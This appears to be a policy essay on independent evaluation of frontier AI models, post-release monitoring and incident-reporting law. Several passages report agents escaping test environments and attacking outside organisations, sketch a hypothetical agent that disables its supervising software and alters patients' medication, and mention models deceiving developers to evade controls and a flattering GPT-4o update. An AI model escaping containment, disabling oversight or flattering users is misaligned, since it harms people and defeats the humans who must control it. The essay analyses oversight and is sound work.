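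Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. This is the most damaging restriction in the four agreements, because one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company is to learn about models the public can't test. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee receives the unredacted report and hears disputes about access and redactions. It is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of OpenAI's structure.

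Other researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees are unlikely to make serious complaints under those conditions. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

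The companies do have some reason for caution. Earlier this year, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that works inside several developers will be an attractive target. That risk is a good reason to make evaluators use company equipment on company premises, but not to stop them from publishing their conclusions.

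### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what evaluators can achieve with deep access. METR tried to determine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because if AI systems increasingly build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them.

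Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic, but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

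METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

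Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company protecting trade secrets would give the same reason, so readers can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

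METR also compared a public safety report with the private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

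The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have discovered the difference between the two versions without permission to read both.

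Readers could still check part of this. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She compared the public findings with Anthropic's written policy and concluded that the company had probably crossed the threshold. Anyone else can make the same comparison and see that the range from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, so the index alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. Cotra also notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing, the same week METR published its assessment, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

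Readers could not check the evidence that mattered most to METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, so the public has little beyond METR's conclusion on that question.

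METR's record gives some reason to trust it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but judged the evidence inadequate. It would probably have rejected the conclusion without evidence that appeared later. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would have left out most of these criticisms. METR (2025) was less critical of an earlier report, finding its redactions justified on balance.

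### Who pays the evaluator

By refusing fees, METR removes one source of bias, and the history of credit ratings suggests that it is an important one. Investors paid for ratings until Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

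The same system produced much worse results in the housing boom. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Fees were not the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But an agency that questioned its models would have lost business to competitors.

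The evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial trouble and found no significant link between an auditor's fees for other services and its willingness to warn that a client might fail. Auditors that miss a collapse may face lawsuits and lose other clients, which probably keeps many of them honest. An evaluator that passes a dangerous AI model runs less of that risk, because the worst harms are rare and hard to trace.

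The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

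Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest effect that came mostly from the worst polluters.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, their results can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rather than the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy for AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again a few weeks later, but two competent teams can get different answers from the same model. The Gujarat factories also had to let auditors in, whereas an AI evaluator that takes no money can still lose its access. METR's account of its spring pilot suggests that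 the worry of losing access also influences an evaluator's choices.

### Remedies

Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar plan, in which a board would assign rating agencies to complex securities. Congress then replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never adopted it. Random assignment is difficult for frontier models because there are few evaluators and their expertise differs widely. A draw among OpenAI's four assessors could give Apollo's work on deception to Goodfire, whose experts study the internal workings of models. A regulator would have to draw separately within each speciality and would need at least two qualified organisations in each.

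Pooled fees are easier to arrange, and they would help evaluators that can't raise money as METR does. Few could match the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR obtained in six months of 2026, and a large donor may have views of its own. Unlike SB 813's fee rule, a pool would also remove evaluators' hope of another contract. FINRA's board, which has a majority of public governors, is a reasonable model for the board that runs the pool.

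Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates for better access. This puts pressure on its independence. The multi-year agreements that Nguyen and colleagues recommend would remove that pressure, provided the developer could end them only for misconduct.

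Examiners who stay at one company for a long time can lose their independence, even if they have legal powers. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia University reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks. The usual remedy is to keep the same organisation but rotate its staff. American law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years. OpenAI's protocols already include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

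A legal right of access would do more than any of these, because changes to fees and terms achieve little if a developer can decline to take part. The EU's AI Office has such a right, and from 2028 Illinois will give one to the auditors it requires. It would prevent companies from leaving a review silently or forbidding all findings about their internal models. The law should also specify who settles disputes over redactions. A public authority could read the full report and decide whether each deletion protects a real secret, but the political pressure on public testers is a reason to let evaluators appeal to a court.

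These remedies all concern evaluators whom somebody has selected. Other researchers also find problems, but developers' terms of use often forbid the tests they need to run, and a company can suspend their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", a promise by developers not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Some tests would need vetting first, because a developer can't tell someone trying to extract a pathogen protocol for research from someone who wants to use it. These researchers would see only public models, so they could not replace METR or Apollo, but they could repeat an official evaluator's tests once a model was on sale. An evaluator that expected such checks would have less reason to be lenient.

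## Who watches models after release?

Even an evaluator with full access to a model before its release can't see what people will do with it afterwards. The developer, its business customers, hospitals and the police could all watch for problems, but each sees only part of what happens.

### What tests before release miss

The Japan AI Safety Institute says AI behaviour is "shaped in operation, not fully determined before deployment". Customers find uses that testers missed, and they also change what a model can do. A model that could only write text during testing becomes more dangerous if somebody connects it to a payment system or laboratory equipment. Developers keep changing their models too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Most of OpenAI's own tests of the update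 had looked good.

Some failures are also too rare to find before release. By the rule of three, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would take about three million trials in which it never occurs, but a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such failures on its first day.

### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
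| Usage records, including prompts, answers and agents' actions | How people use the model, and what happened just before a failure | The developer, or the company that built a product on the model |
| Alerts from classifiers, programs that score conversations for danger | Possible misuse, often within seconds | The developer or a cloud company |
| Human review | Whether an alert was real | The developer and its contractors |
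| User reports | Harms that no classifier was looking for | The developer, the product's maker or a regulator |
| Incident databases | Patterns across companies | Nonprofits, universities and the OECD |
| Studies of effects on society | Slow changes in jobs, learning or health | Universities, statistical offices, schools and hospitals |

A hospital may know that a patient was harmed but not what the model was asked to do, while the developer may have the prompt but never learn of the harm. Rao and colleagues note that developers don't know how people use a model inside another company's product unless that company monitors the use and reports it to the developer. Employers similarly lack information about how staff use chatbots through personal accounts.

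The NIST report AI 800-4 draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether attackers can misuse it, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects people on a large scale. Participants said that all six lacked good methods. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what to do when they found an anomaly.

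Incident databases use different criteria from one another and depend heavily on news coverage, so a famous chatbot's minor mistake is more likely to get an entry than a serious near miss inside a company. Monitoring is also short of money, because customers rarely pay extra for it. Outside evaluators could help, but participants complained that outside evaluations are often one-offs.

### A million false alarms a day

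Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with a model, and one in a million is dangerous, for example because someone is extracting instructions for making a pathogen. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

1,000 × 0.9 = 900 true alerts

999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false alerts.

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each alert can check 140 in a seven-hour day. The company would need about 7,150 reviewers on duty every day, or roughly 10,000 employees working five days a week. Each would see a real case about once every eight working days, and might well have stopped reading carefully by then.

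A slower second classifier could sort the alerts first. If it kept 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would get 810 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day, which about 110 employees could handle. But the company would miss 190 dangerous conversations a day instead of 100. The second classifier would also let through more false alerts if it made the same mistakes as the first.

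Reviewing accounts rather than single conversations also helps. Suppose 200 million people each have five conversations a day, and the company reviews only accounts with at least three alerts in 30 days. An innocent user would average 0.15 false alerts over that period. If these occur at random, about 0.05% of innocent users would have three or more, so reviewers would check about 100,000 innocent accounts a month instead of 30 million false alerts. This method is also more likely to catch someone who extracts a protocol piece by piece. But false alerts aren't random, since a working virologist would set off many of them. A criminal could also avoid review by opening a new account for each question.

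The company can't easily confirm that its classifier catches 90%, either. The 100 conversations it misses each day are scattered among 999 million that nobody reads, so reviewers would have to read about ten million to find one. More practically, an outside tester could plant dangerous conversations. If the classifier caught 900 of 1,000, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, though real criminals' conversations may be harder to detect than planted ones.

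A good monitoring rule in a standard would make the developer report how often its classifier misses dangerous conversations and how often it raises false alerts, with both rates measured independently on planted conversations. The developer would also report the daily number of alerts, the share that people review and how long the reviews take. The rule could then set a deadline for reviewing the most serious alerts. Simpler rules would work less well. A company could meet a requirement to "detect 90% of dangerous conversations" by flagging everything, and a 0.1% limit on false alerts still allows a million a day. If people had to review every alert, the company would have a reason to make its classifier less sensitive.

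### Agents that left their test environments

A developer that runs capable agents internally has to start monitoring before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. AISI's accident in the same month showed that government testers can lose control of agents too.

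In October, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published guidance on such events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments.

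The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, whether or not they affect anyone outside. Actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking with hidden instructions don't count, because somebody did instruct the agent. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

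Developers should give agents access only to what a task requires, restrict them to approved network addresses, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Developers should be able to stop an agent quickly, keep their monitors secure, and check that containment works before restarting the agent. They should also give outsiders a way to report problems, so that a company under attack can reach the developer. After an incident, the developer should work with those affected, notify the government, and share information publicly.

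Developers can ignore any of this. The agencies have also left a common severity scale for future work. Until one exists, a developer could dismiss an escape as minor even if a competitor would report it to the government. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends planning as if "incidents are inevitable" and evaluating whether operators can see what a system is doing and contain it. Operators who can't tell how far an incident has spread may have to shut everything down.

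### One incident under three laws

Imagine that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that one of its agents has switched off the software supervising it and changed patients' medication. The agent works at hospitals in Los Angeles, New York and Lyon, and a patient has died in each city. That same day, the developer's engineers determine that they had lost control of the model. The developer earns more than $500 million a year.

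| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | The frontier developer | The large frontier developer | The developer of a model with systemic risk |
| To whom | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
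| Deadline | 16 March (15 days) | 4 March (72 hours) | "Without undue delay", or 11 March under the code of practice (10 days for a death) |
| What happens next | Officials may pass the report to other authorities | The state can seek fines for failure to report | The AI Office can investigate and restrict the model |

If the agent is still running and could kill again, California gives the developer a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The developer's regular report must give the nature and date of the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A nurse could report the incident too, because the state must also accept reports from the public, as a copy of the bill from the law firm Sidley shows.

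California officials can share the developer's report with the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the public can't obtain it through a records request. The public gets only an anonymised annual summary, which starts in 2027 according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Fines under the law can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). But the law doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to investigate the deaths, and it doesn't give the office the power to take the agent out of use.

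Under the European code of practice, the developer would update its first report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. This works better than a single deadline, because a company reporting within 72 hours will know little about the cause. From December 2027, the makers of some high-risk AI systems will also have to follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days.

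The laws have a larger gap in what they count as an incident. Suppose a nurse had noticed the changed doses before any patient took them. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In that case, the developer could reasonably conclude it had nothing to report. The European definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on harm that has already happened.

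The break-in at Hugging Face might not have had to be reported under either law, because it happened during a test and no one has reported any injuries. The voluntary American guidance covers both that kind of escape and the nurse's near miss. Legislators could copy its definitions and require at least the large developers to file a short report of every control incident, even if it harmed nobody.

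### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission may soon learn how far its AI law applies inside developers' own laboratories. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

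In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc said the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU.

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

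The Act's plain wording supports the lawyers. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an escape is not a planned trial. The Commission can reply that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and that under its 2025 guidelines a model's life cycle starts with its main training run. This argument is stronger if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale.

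If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover an agent that breaks into a company the day before its release, but would cover the same attack a day later. Computer crime laws and civil claims would apply in both cases, but only after someone has been harmed. Without regulating research itself, the EU could narrow the gap by requiring developers to disclose, before selling a model, every control incident that occurred during its development.

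### Models whose makers can't see their use

A developer that publishes a model's weights can count downloads, but it can't read what people type into copies on their own computers. A participant in NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another pointed out that people can retrain models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't look for this. Incident-reporting laws don't help much, because California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

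Others can see some of how released models are used. Cloud companies can monitor the copies they host, and Hugging Face can see the altered versions that people upload. Security companies may find signs of a particular model in the attacks they investigate. For the pathogen requirement, the best place to look may be the companies that make DNA to order, because they can screen a customer's sequences for dangerous ones without knowing which model, if any, the customer used.

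Since an open release is permanent, a standard should require more evidence beforehand, including tests with the safeguards removed. Somebody should also retest the model as attackers develop better tools. Government institutes can do this, as they did with DeepSeek, and hospitals and software companies could learn from a bad result which attacks to prepare for.

### Sharing data without exposing users

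Closed models leave records of their use, but these can include what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also block sharing. Removing names isn't enough, because the time and details of an agent's actions can reveal who was using it.

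Companies can publish summaries instead. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to sort conversations by subject and reports only on groups above a minimum size. This works well for learning how many people ask for medical advice but poorly for finding 1,000 dangerous conversations among a billion, since many of those would fall into groups too small to report.

Outside researchers can also study a company's records without receiving them. A researcher writes an analysis, the company approves it and runs it on the real data, and only the result leaves the company. OpenMined, an American nonprofit, develops software for this. The US centre has signed a collaborative research and development agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST.

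The company can also add random noise to each answer, a method called differential privacy. For a simple count, it can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. Adding or removing any one conversation changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, and the noise changes the count by 10 on average. An error of 10 hardly matters for a count of 1,000, but it makes a count of three useless. Hiding everything one person said takes more noise, in proportion to the number of conversations that person may have had.

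These methods protect users from researchers, but the company still chooses which records to include and which questions to allow. An evaluator working inside the company could check whether the records are complete.

### Who should collect the reports

Aviation had to solve a similar problem. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

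The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the programme in 1976 and removes the names from reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes their causes but can't punish anyone.

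One view is that AI companies should mostly share warnings about problems with each other. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this continuous exchange, meant for learning and prevention, from formal reports to a government body. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange for its members. The forum can pass on a warning quickly, but a developer outside it may miss the warning, as TWA's pilots did.

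Others want the government to collect the reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, which would receive validated, first-hand accounts instead of relying on the news. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), gives NIST the lead in adding AI to incident response standards. After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, NIST identified sharing incident information and clarifying who is responsible as areas for future work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Emil Michael of the Pentagon is supposed to build a reporting system for the President's task force.

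NIST would be the better choice to collect reports of near misses. Like NASA, it has technical staff and no power to punish the companies that report to it. A developer that has quarrelled with the Pentagon would hesitate to send the Pentagon a list of its own mistakes. One drawback is that NIST belongs to a politically controlled department, so Congress would have to protect the reports by law. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, which would save developers from writing the same report twice.

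Anonymity would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots in the aviation model. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so experts could often guess which one a report described. Developers would therefore need a rule that stops regulators from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company that sent it. The rule shouldn't cover incidents that caused harm, which should still go to a regulator with the power to act.

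AI also has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. In the imagined hospital case, officials in New York would hear of the deaths within three days, those in Brussels within ten and those in California within fifteen, but none would have to publish the cause so that other developers could avoid the same mistake.
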